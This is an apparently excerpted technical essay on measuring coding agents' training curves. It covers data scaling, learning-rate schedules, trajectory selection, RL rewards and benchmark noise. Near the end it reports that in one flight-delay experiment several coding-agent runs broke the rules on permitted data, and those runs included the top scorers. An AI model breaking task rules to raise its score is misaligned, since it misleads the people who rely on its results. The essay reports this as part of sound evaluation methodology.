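Other groups disagree about how much such filtering matters. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Klear Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, fine-tuned an 8B model on about 66,000 examples of software tasks and found that excluding trajectories that failed their tests had a negligible effect at that scale. Failed attempts still contain sensible searches and edits, so a model can presumably learn from them how to operate the tools. A trajectory is a less uniform unit of training material than a token of a given text, so two curves plotted against the number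 of trajectories can measure quite different things.

### A curve that levels off

Song and colleagues report the clearest bend in a training curve. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on trajectories from two strong open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and tested it with up to 150 turns per task. As the number of training samples increased from 0 to 60,000, the pass rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. They describe the growth as logarithmic, but write that the benefit of additional data begins to plateau beyond 48,000 samples, which they take as a sign that training by imitation was approaching saturation.

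This conclusion contradicts the other fine-tuning studies, and it rests on a short stretch of the curve. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 samples is a 25% increase, or about a third of a doubling. If the agent had been gaining five points per doubling, a perfect log-linear trend would add only 1.6 points over that stretch, or eight tasks out of 500. An agent still exactly on the trend would therefore seem to be levelling off if its gains were measured in points per thousand samples. To tell a real plateau from a continuing log-linear trend, the team would have needed well over 60,000 samples, perhaps 100,000 or 200,000.

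The curve's sample count may also include repeats. The paper's summary of the fine-tuning data adds up to 12,567 trajectories, and the team trained for five epochs. That makes about 63,000 samples if repeats count, close to the 60,000 at the end of the curve. If the team did count a trajectory each time the model trained on it, the plateau began near the end of the fourth pass. It would then show that a fifth pass over the same trajectories adds little, which is a much weaker finding than showing that new trajectories would add little.

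Over the same range, the agent's average number of turns per task fell from about 115 to 94, and the amount of text it wrote while thinking fell from about 14,800 tokens to 12,700. Extra training could therefore make the agent cheaper to run as well as more successful, but the pass rate doesn't measure the saving.

Data selection also affected the final score. In the main version, Song and colleagues excluded tasks that the stronger models always solved or always failed, much as Fu and colleagues did, and the agent solved 57.8% of the benchmark. When they instead sampled at random from all successful trajectories, it solved 54.2%. A team that saw its curve flatten at 54% might have concluded that imitation could not improve the agent further, even though better selection from the same pool added 3.6 points.

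### Comparing the curves

The next table puts the curves together. All the percentages are pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source | Base model | Stage | End of the horizontal axis | Pass rate there | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | Mid-training | about 6,000 steps (estimate) | 49.9% and 54.9% | Not saturated |
| Fu and colleagues, SWE-agent | Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | Fine-tuning | about 484 steps | 62.4% and 66.0% | Not saturated |
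| Fu and colleagues, OpenHands | Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | Fine-tuning | 544 steps | 59.8% and 65.0% | Not saturated |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Fine-tuning | 491 trajectories | 20.6% | Not saturated |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Fine-tuning | 8,209 trajectories | 38.0% | Not saturated |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Fine-tuning | 16,639 trajectories | 22.8% | Not saturated in the range tested |
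| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | Fine-tuning | about 60,000 samples | 57.8% | Plateau beyond 48,000 |

Teams reported "no saturation" at scores of 20.6% and 66.0%, and with 491 trajectories and about 14,000. The phrase evidently means that the curve was still rising at the largest scale a team could reach, whatever its performance there. A team that stops when it runs out of data or money will usually stop before the curve flattens.

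Four of the projects fine-tuned the same 32B model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which solves only 6% or 7% of the benchmark before training, so their results allow a rough check on how well one project's curve predicts another's scores. A log-linear trend through the end points of Pan and colleagues (491 trajectories, 20.6%) and Zeng and colleagues (8,209 trajectories, 38.0%) gains about 14 points per tenfold increase in data. The trend predicts 40.6% at the 12,567 trajectories that Song and colleagues list, but their agent reached 57.8%, which would have required about 200,000 trajectories on the same trend.

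Wang and colleagues' 32B model, by contrast, scored below the line. It reached 34.0%, while the line predicts 42% to 43% for the roughly 17,000 trajectories they had.

So the forecast that more training would help was right in that scores kept rising, but the size of the data set explains only part of the rise. Song and colleagues had stronger models to imitate. They also trained on trajectories of up to 80,000 tokens, whereas Zeng and colleagues had a limit of about 32,000, which they say may be too short for trajectories with more than 50 rounds. A team that had spent its whole budget on more data for the older training recipe would have fallen far behind one that changed the recipe. The comparison can't show which change mattered most, because several were made at once.

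The studies differ in how many turns they allow per task, and the effect of this limit can be measured. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 30 turns when scoring their training curve. When they allowed 75, the same 32B model's score rose from 34.0% to 36.6% with no further training. Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect over a wider range. Their finished agent solved 28.2% of the tasks with 10 turns and 38.0% with 100, although raising the limit from 75 to 100 added only one point. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of extra turns began to level off beyond 125.

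A low turn limit can also distort the shape of a training curve. If an agent learns to solve harder tasks that need 60 turns but the test stops it at 30, the curve may flatten while the agent is still getting better. None of these teams has shown that this happened in its own curve, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with a plateau measured under a low limit, and with comparisons between a 30-turn curve and a 300-turn one.

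### Curves from reinforcement learning

RL training scores the agent's attempts at every step, so a team can get a curve on training tasks just by plotting the average reward. Testing on held-out tasks takes additional runs, and some teams report only the scores before and after training.

Song and colleagues applied RL to their fine-tuned 32B agent, with 32 tasks per step and four attempts at each. The average reward on the training tasks rose steadily from 0.35 and then levelled off at its peak. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. A 4B model trained in the same two stages scored 27.6% after fine-tuning and 33.4% after RL. The earlier plateau, if it was one, was therefore a limit of fine-tuning rather than of the model.

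The starting reward of 0.35 isn't directly comparable to the 57.8% of the benchmark that the agent already solved, because the tasks and the scoring differed. The RL tasks followed the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, from which the team had removed the tasks that stronger models always solved. An agent earned 1 for submitting a correct patch, or 0.5 if it ran out of turns, tokens or time and the program submitted a correct patch for it. Reward can therefore rise because the agent solves more tasks or because it learns to finish sooner, and the average doesn't separate the two.

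The team introduced the half reward because of a failure early in training. About 20% of attempts were hitting a limit before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rewriting its own tests. These attempts received no reward, even though the code already solved the task in 24.3% of them. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed.

Another way to handle unfinished attempts is to leave them out of the update. DeepSWE, a 2025 project by Luo and colleagues, did this while training Qwen3-32B with RL alone, and its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 steps. When Song and colleagues tried the same method, the reward declined until training collapsed. They attributed the difference to DeepSWE starting RL without a fine-tuning stage and using easier problems, but didn't test these explanations separately. Since the same technique had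 such different results in the two projects, a rising RL curve is poor evidence of what will happen when the starting model or the tasks change.

Simpler ways of training an agent on its own successes have also had mixed results. Pan and colleagues let their fine-tuned 32B agent attempt more tasks in OpenHands and then fine-tuned it on its own trajectories. They describe this as ineffective. The same general approach raised the agent's score to 19.7% on SWE-bench Lite in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through a more fixed sequence of stages.

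Wang and colleagues tried two methods of offline RL, which learns from stored trajectories, both successful and failed, instead of generating new ones at each step. The methods reached 17.0% and 17.2% with 1,800 trajectories. Plain fine-tuning reached 18.0% with 2,000 successful trajectories, so learning from failures as well brought no visible advantage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the successes, which came from DeepSeek-V3, were too uniform, and that the failures, some of which came from the model being trained, added noise.

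## Why training steps and training data are different measures

A learning curve shows the scores of checkpoints from a single training run, while a data-scaling curve shows the scores of separate, finished runs that each used a different amount of data. *daVinci-Dev* plots checkpoints from one run and concludes that performance scales predictably with "training steps and data consumption", as if these were the same quantity. Pan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a new model for each training set size.

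In a single pass over fresh data, steps and data grow together. Each step of the *daVinci-Dev* run used another 1,024 samples, so halfway through the run the model had seen half of the data. But a model halfway through a long run differs from one that has finished a run on half of the data. A team needs the learning curve to decide whether to stop a run, but it needs results from finished models to decide whether to collect more data, because those are the models it will use.

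The improvement seen over training steps can be very different from what the training data adds to the final model. In *daVinci-Dev*, the 32B model climbed to about 50% during mid-training, which is normally followed by fine-tuning. A 32B model that was only fine-tuned scored 53.0%, and one that was mid-trained first scored 53.6%, a difference of three tasks out of 500. For the 72B model, adding mid-training raised the score from 56.6% to 57.8%. Fine-tuning alone could therefore supply most of the improvement on the learning curve, which makes sense because the mid-training mixture contained the same successful trajectories. With a weaker set of fine-tuning trajectories, mid-training on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests added more, 4.7 points for the 32B model and 8.4 for the 72B.

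### How the learning rate changes during a run

Most training runs change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as they go. A common schedule has a short warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak, followed by cosine decay:

*η*(*s*) = ½ *η*max [1 + cos(π(*s* − *w*)/(*T* − *w*))]

Here *s* is the current step, *w* is the number of warmup steps and *T* is the planned length of the run. When warmup ends, the cosine is 1 and the rate is at its peak. Halfway through the decay, the cosine is 0 and the rate is half the peak. At the end, the cosine is −1 and the rate is zero, though many teams end the decay at a tenth of the peak instead. The rate falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end.

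The formula includes the planned length *T*, so the learning rate at a given step depends on when the run is due to finish. *daVinci-Dev* used a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵, with warmup for the first 5% of steps and cosine decay over the rest of the epoch, about 6,000 steps in all. The table compares that schedule with one for a run twice as long, assuming that both end at zero.

| Step | Learning rate, 6,000-step run | Learning rate, 12,000-step run |
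|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% of peak | 50% of peak |
| 1,500 | 89% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 54% | 89% |
| 4,500 | 16% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 0% | 54% |
| 12,000 | – | 0% |

At step 6,000 both models have seen the same number of samples, but the shorter run has finished and the longer one is still making large updates. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the weights. Large updates make faster progress but let this noise keep disturbing the weights, while smaller updates let them settle. *Straight to Zero* (2025), which trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, argues that decaying the learning rate to zero helps because it reduces the effect of this noise, which is the main thing slowing progress for a long phase of training.

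The 12,000-step run would therefore not follow the 6,000-step curve. At step 6,000 it would probably be behind the finished shorter run, and it would catch up only as its learning rate fell. The team also could not get the longer curve by continuing the original run, because its learning rate would already be zero and further steps would not change the model.

### What a half-finished run underestimates

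The best-known case of this problem comes from pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) traces part of that conclusion to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier study used one schedule length for all its models and measured losses partway through training. Those losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule set for the shorter run, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

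Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size of model with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At every amount of compute, the lowest loss came from a run in the last 15% of its schedule. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using as much compute as the 280-billion-weight Gopher but about four times as much data. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, while most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

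A team that reads its own learning curve as if each checkpoint were a finished run will overestimate the gain from longer training. Only the last checkpoint has had the full benefit of the falling learning rate, so the curve rises more steeply than a curve through finished runs would. In an invented example, a finished 3,000-step run scores 52% and a finished 6,000-step run scores 55%, but the longer run was at 50% when it passed step 3,000. Its learning curve therefore shows a gain of five points per doubling, when doubling the length of a finished run gained only three. The logarithmic axis makes this harder to notice. In the *daVinci-Dev* schedule, the learning rate falls from about half its peak to its final value within the last doubling of steps, which is also where people look for signs of flattening.

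*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) repeated the comparison on a smaller model and again found that the schedule that ended at a given step gave the best result at that step. It warns against extrapolating a cosine run's loss past the end of its schedule, because the falling learning rate produces the late improvement. Raising the rate again to continue the run makes the loss spike, and the model recovers slowly.

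The paper's alternative is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lower it to zero over roughly the last 20% of steps, called the cooldown. Loss drops sharply during the cooldown and ends up about where it would in a well-tuned cosine run. A team can save checkpoints from the constant phase and give each its own cooldown, producing finished models for several training lengths from one main run. Training separate models for 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 steps takes 11,250 steps in total, while a shared constant phase with four cooldowns takes 7,050. That is about a thousand more than a single 6,000-step run, which seems well worth it for a team that wants to know how much more data would help.

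Later work tries to predict how a change of schedule affects loss. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) uses a theoretical bound on the error of much simpler training problems, whose loss surface is a single valley. The bound drops suddenly during a cooldown, much as the loss of real language models does. The paper also considers how to extend a schedule to between 1.5 and 4 times its original length. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (2024) compares predicted and actual losses for various schedules on runs of 100 to 300 billion tokens. Three families of schedule gave different losses after 3 billion tokens, but the gaps had narrowed by 100 billion, more slowly for larger models. In long runs, the final learning rate may matter more than the path taken to reach it. *Straight to Zero* finds that the advantage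 of decaying the rate to zero, rather than to a tenth of its peak, grows as a model trains on more tokens per weight.

These results concern loss, and nobody has published the equivalent comparison for a coding agent's pass rate. The evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. In the 2024 study of cooldowns, a model with a billion weights was trained on 100 billion tokens, and some of its benchmark scores jumped as the cooldown began while others did not. Decaying the cosine schedule to zero instead of a tenth of the peak lowered the loss, but it also slightly lowered the average benchmark score, from 46.3 to 45.9. So the learning rate probably steepens the *daVinci-Dev* curves, but the effect could be anything from almost nothing to several points.

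### Passes over the same data

Once a training run starts repeating examples, further steps add no new data. Fu and colleagues trained for five epochs of about 100 steps each, so the last four-fifths of the run used no new examples.

The points on the paper's curve may be checkpoints from one such run or separate finished runs on subsets of the data. If they are checkpoints, step 199, the earliest the paper names, falls near the end of the second pass through the data. The whole rise from there to step 544 would then come from repeated trajectories, while the cosine schedule would have cut the learning rate from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. If each point is instead a finished five-epoch run, step 199 represents a model trained on about 5,100 trajectories, and the curve does support paying for more of them.

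A model usually learns less from a repeated example than from a new one. After a few passes, it already gives high probability to the tokens in a trajectory, so the updates get smaller, and more of what remains to learn is specific to that trajectory. How quickly repeated examples lose value depends on the kind of training.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of repeating problems in RL on mathematics. They kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated problems more often in runs with smaller problem sets. Each set had the same mix of difficulty. Using each problem 25 times did not significantly harm performance on unseen problems, even though the model saw only a twenty-fifth as many different problems in training. At 100 uses per problem, the model clearly overfitted, meaning that it got better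 at the training problems but worse at new ones.

That is encouraging for teams that train coding agents with RL, where tasks are expensive to build. It is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because each epoch of fine-tuning repeats the same trajectories token for token. In RL the model makes fresh attempts each time a problem returns, so it rarely trains on the same text twice. The closest evidence for coding agents is the curve from Song and colleagues. If their sample count includes repeats, the curve began to level off near the end of the fourth pass.

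The design that Tan and colleagues used also separates the amount of training data from the number of training steps, which data-scaling curves usually combine. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, ten times as many trajectories means ten times as many updates to the weights. A model trained on the small set may do badly because it saw too few different examples or because training stopped too soon. To tell these apart, a team would have to train on the small set for more epochs, until the number of steps matched that of the large set.

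### Which data the curve adds

Even a careful data-scaling curve describes the effect of adding a particular kind of data. Pan and colleagues compared three ways of growing their training set, using models trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. The first added trajectories at random, up to all 491. The second kept only one trajectory per task, which left 294, and added tasks at random. The third also kept one per task, but added whole repositories in alphabetical order. Similar amounts of data gave similar results, although adding whole repositories gave better results at first than adding single tasks at random. The team concluded that variety was not yet a bottleneck and that collecting more trajectories, including several for the same task, would probably help.

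Their failed attempt to train the agent on its own successes shows the limits of that advice. Adding 868 of those trajectories to the 491 from stronger models nearly tripled the training set, but the 32B model trained on the mixture scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, down from 15.3%.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) is the most thorough study of how the kind of data changes a scaling curve. It covers agents that operate apps such as shops, music players and messaging services. The team had a language model write 64 simulated apps with 10,472 tools between them, 458,752 tasks, and a program to check each task. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, supplied one successful trajectory per task. The team then fine-tuned 849 models, with 2B to 27B parameters, on different selections of these trajectories for at most one epoch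 each.

The selections varied in four ways: the number of apps (*A*), the number of task instructions per app (*T*), the number of different starting databases per instruction (*S*) and the amount of irrelevant data in each database (*D*). The total number of tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*. The team scored the models on AppWorld, an existing benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, and on four new simulated apps. It rescaled the scores so that 0 is the model's score before training and 1 is the best score of any trained model.

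The best selection of tasks depended on how many were used. With 64 to 512 tasks, the 9B model learned most when they all came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, it did best when they came from all 64 apps. Similarly, one database per instruction was best up to 512 tasks, two up to 4,096, and four beyond that. There was still more to learn from the small sets, since even 1,024 tasks in an app typically used only about half of its tools.

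This may explain why variety made so little difference in Pan and colleagues' results. Their 491 trajectories fall in the range where Szot and colleagues found that concentrating on a few apps worked better, and Pan and colleagues' training also got a better start when they added whole repositories. With ten times as many trajectories, their advice to collect more regardless of source could well be wrong. But the crossover might come at a different size for software repositories than for shopping apps.

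To predict a model's score *P*, Szot and colleagues fitted

*P* = σ(*c*₀ + *c*₁ log₂(*A* · *S* · *D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ log₂ *T*)^*ν*

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from the data. The first factor is the ceiling, and it depends on the variety of apps and databases. The second is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, and it depends on the number of instructions per app.

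With the constants fitted for the 9B model, the predicted score is 0.62 for 1,024 tasks from eight apps (*S* = 1, *D* = 2). If the team expands the set to 8,192 tasks by writing eight times as many instructions for the same apps, the predicted score rises to 0.66, just below the ceiling of 0.67. If it instead reaches 8,192 tasks by building 56 more apps, with the same number of instructions per app, the predicted score rises to 0.75. A team that only added instructions would see its curve flatten and might conclude that more training on this kind of data would not help.

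To test the law, the team held out the 25% of runs that used the most compute and fitted the constants on the rest. Some held-out runs used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The law's average error on the held-out runs was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a law that used only the total number of tasks. Counting tokens or compute instead of tasks didn't help. The task-count law could also level off, but only at the same ceiling for every mixture.

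This unusually demanding extrapolation test is good evidence that quantity alone is a poor guide. The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. Its errors varied by model size, from 0.004 for the 2B model to 0.051 for the 4B, and the fitted exponent *ν* ranged from 0.05 to 20, so the individual constants probably mean little. The team also chose the form of the law after studying how its runs behaved, apparently including large ones. On SimSAT, a separate set of synthetic tool-use trajectories, the team again found that variety helped only with larger budgets, but it validated the full law only on data from the 64 simulated apps.

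Training on a large amount of data can make an agent worse if the data is unsuitable. The team also trained its 4B and 9B models on a public NVIDIA set of about 335,000 tool-use trajectories, in which a language model made up the tools' responses. The agents scored lower than before training in five of eight comparisons.

For coding agents, the clearest evidence that fewer trajectories can be better comes from Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*. They started with 32,161 successful trajectories from OpenHands and selected a tenth of them. They favoured trajectories in which the agent looked at the code before editing it, tested the result, rarely made failed tool calls, didn't repeat itself and didn't look up the answer in the repository's history. They also favoured small patches and a variety of issues. A language model then graded each stretch of the selected trajectories.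 Only stretches that scored at least 7 out of 10 counted towards the loss, and the rest stayed in as context. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random 10% | All 32,161 | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 44.8 | 41.2 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

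For GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the full set instead of a random tenth gained only 1.8 points, which looks like saturation. Choosing and grading the trajectories gained another ten points with a tenth of the data. For the two Qwen models, the tenfold increase in data gained about ten points, so a data-scaling curve would have suggested that more data was still helping, but selection still did better.

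The random tenth may look worse than it should because the runs otherwise shared the same training settings, and one pass over it takes about 100 steps at a batch size of 32, compared with about 1,000 for the full set. The selected tenth was just as small but beat the full set on all three models, so extra steps can't explain its better results.

Most of the advantage came from grading the stretches within each trajectory. Without that stage, the selected tenth scored below the full set for both Qwen models, by 2.2 and 0.8 points. Zheng and colleagues chose the 10% share and the pass mark of 7 by testing Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, which probably inflates that model's 53.2% score a little. They kept the same settings for the other two models and for SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, and the selected tenth beat the full set there too.

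## Random error in a measured pass rate

Studies of coding agents often report gains of between half a point and three points, and chance can produce differences of that size. The score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark happens to include, and the agent may solve different tasks if it tries again. Training on the same data can also produce a better or worse model with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the examples and other random choices. These errors can raise or lower a score, unlike faulty tests, which shift scores in one direction.

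### The standard error on 500 tasks

Suppose a benchmark's tasks are a random draw from a large supply of similar bug reports, and that an agent would solve a share *p* of the whole supply. Each task then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over *N* tasks has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N* to get the pass rate divides the variance by *N*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

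SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

At a pass rate of 55% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, on each side, from 50.6% to 59.4%.

The formula roughly matches the errors measured on real agents. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) estimated the SWE-bench Verified scores of 107 systems from a few random tasks each. With five tasks, the estimates missed the full scores by 17.5 points on average, and with 20 tasks, they missed by 8.2 points. For an agent near 55%, the formula predicts average errors of about 18 and 9 points.

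The standard error of 2.2 points assumes that tasks are independent, but 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, Django, so an agent that knows Django well gains on many tasks at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Nobody seems to have published the corrected figure for SWE-bench Verified, but 2.2 points probably understates the uncertainty about how an agent would do on other repositories.

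### What repeated runs show

If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ* and a team averages *K* runs of the benchmark, the variance of the average score has two parts:

Variance = [Var(*pᵢ*) + (1/*K*) × mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / *N*

Var(*pᵢ*) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. The more they differ, the more the score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Extra runs (a larger *K*) reduce only the other part of the variance, which comes from luck in the attempts.

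Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the pass rate varies by chance when a model attempts the same tasks repeatedly. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words), running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

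Setting the temperature to zero, as *daVinci-Dev* did, should make a model always choose the most likely token. The scores still varied about as much, because small differences in how the hardware rounds and groups calculations can change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning about a Django task was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Lowering the temperature can also change the underlying pass rate. One agent scored 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

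If the standard deviation between runs is the median 1.5 points, luck in the attempts accounts for a little under half of the variance of a single score near 55%. Averaging two runs therefore lowers the standard error only from 2.2 points to 2.0, and averaging four lowers it to 1.8. Even unlimited runs would not lower it below about 1.6.

A team can estimate this luck from two runs instead of ten. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that per-task results contain much more information than totals. If an agent passes task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two runs disagree on that task with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). So if two runs disagree on a share *d* of the *N* tasks, the standard deviation between runs is about √(*d*/(2*N*)). For example, if two runs of the same agent disagree on about 112 of 500 tasks, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

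Results on a single task can be even less stable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs than between the pairings' averages. A team comparing two pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

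### Comparing checkpoints task by task

Most of the error from the choice of tasks cancels when two checkpoints attempt the same ones. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise, and the difference between them barely changes. To benefit from this, a team has to compare results task by task. If the later checkpoint solves *b* tasks that the earlier one failed, and fails *c* tasks that the earlier one solved, the standard error of the difference is

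SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

Suppose the score rises from 55% to 58% because the later checkpoint gained 63 tasks and lost 48. The paired standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 if the two scores are treated as coming from different sets of tasks. The rise isn't statistically significant by either measure, and two runs of the same agent would also differ on about 111 tasks.

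Pairing helps most when combined with repeated runs. Wang compared two RL runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified throughout training. One curve lay above the other at every step. When the tasks were treated as separate samples, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints as well raised it to 3.5, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as random variation between attempts.

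The next table gives estimates of the smallest significant difference between two related checkpoints near 55%, based on that ratio and the median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs averaged per checkpoint | Comparing only the totals | Comparing task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 5.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |

*daVinci-Dev* averaged four runs, so the relevant threshold is at least 2.2 points. Extra pull requests in other languages raised its 32B model's score by 2.5 points, just above the threshold, and its 72B model's score by 0.7 points, well below it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models, which is useful for comparing a whole series of checkpoints.

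Fu and colleagues claim that larger models benefit more from scaling, partly because the 72B model's lead over the 32B model grew by half a point in SWE-agent. That change is calculated from four scores, each averaged over two runs. Random variation between attempts gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the change a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the true gap had stayed constant, the measured gap would still have moved by half a point or more about 80% of the time. Detecting a real half-point change with 80% probability would take about 280 runs of each of the four checkpoints.

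These numbers don't show that the 72B model's lead grew. In OpenHands, the lead cited as further evidence was the same at both steps. The evidence that the 72B model is better is much stronger, since it led by more than three points in all four comparisons.

### Training again with another seed

You can't tell how a second training run would have turned out by evaluating the same checkpoint more times. Random variation in training affects many tasks together, so it doesn't average out across the benchmark the way random variation between separate attempts does.

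The cleanest measurements of how training seeds affect scores come from outside agent training. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pre-trained ten language models that differed only in their seeds. They used the spread of the ten final scores as a reference value for seed variation on each benchmark, and also measured how steadily scores rose over 21 checkpoints per model. The effect of the seed depends on the benchmark. When Wang compared pairs of models trained with different seeds, they differed more often than chance would explain on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and less often on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In a 2020 experiment that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite, fine-tuning one pre-trained model 2,100 times with different seeds produced substantial differences.

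The evidence for coding agents is limited. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, fine-tuned agents on trajectories from GLM models and tested 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. But the spread was similar for models the team had downloaded and not trained, which suggests that at least some of the seeds changed only the test, not the training. If so, the figures again mostly measure luck in the attempts. In one experiment, two seeds favoured one way of shortening long trajectories, and the third favoured another by 2.2 points.

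*SVR* (2026) repeated its training with three seeds, though for a reasoning model trained with RL. The three models ended their attempts about equally often but varied more in which problems they ended too early, so a stable total can hide changes in individual tasks.

Seeds probably affect learning curves and data-scaling curves differently. A lucky seed may raise a whole learning curve without adding visible scatter, but on a data-scaling curve the seed's effect varies from point to point. The typical size of that effect can also change with the amount of data. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) repeated the training of models that estimate their own uncertainty and found that the error from relying on one seed was concentrated at particular amounts of data. On one dataset, it reached 40% of the average score at 500 examples. Repeating only the largest training run would not reveal such an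 error.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Teams often test many checkpoints and report the highest score. Even if all the checkpoints are equally good, the highest score will be above their true pass rate, because it is the one with the most favorable random error. With normally distributed errors, the best of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations too high, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of twenty 1.9. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, these overestimates are 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8 points.

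Plotting the best checkpoint score from each run can make a scaling trend appear where there is none. If a short run has five checkpoints and a run four times as long has twenty, the longer run looks about a point better even if the extra training did nothing.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, for example, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35B model to write code with machine-checked proofs. In one experiment, the model also had to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified. In the version without a separate model to help with proofs, the best result on held-out tasks was 68.8% of issues resolved, up from 62.4%, but their test found no trend over training (*p* = 0.67).

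All the percentages in that experiment fit a held-out set of 109 tasks, so the 6.4-point gain was probably seven tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 3.2 points on 109. The best of ten tests of an unchanging agent would then exceed its true pass rate by about five points on average, which accounts for most of the gain. The version with the helper model rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, with a clear trend (*p* = 0.0008). The trend test can distinguish the two cases when the best scores can't, because it uses every checkpoint.

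Choosing the highest score can select for rule-breaking as well as luck. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, including the seven with the highest scores.

Running the chosen checkpoint again and reporting only the new score removes the upward bias from lucky attempts, but not the bias from choosing the checkpoint by its score on those same tasks. To avoid the second bias, the team has to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

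### How noise hides or creates a plateau

A plateau is a change in slope, which is harder to measure than a difference between two scores. The invented agent from earlier gains three points per doubling, so it should score about 55% at 1,000 steps, 58% at 2,000 and 61% at 4,000. If training stopped helping at 2,000 steps, the last score would be 58% instead. The amount of bend in three such scores is

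(*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*P*₃ − *P*₂) = 2*P*₂ − *P*₁ − *P*₃

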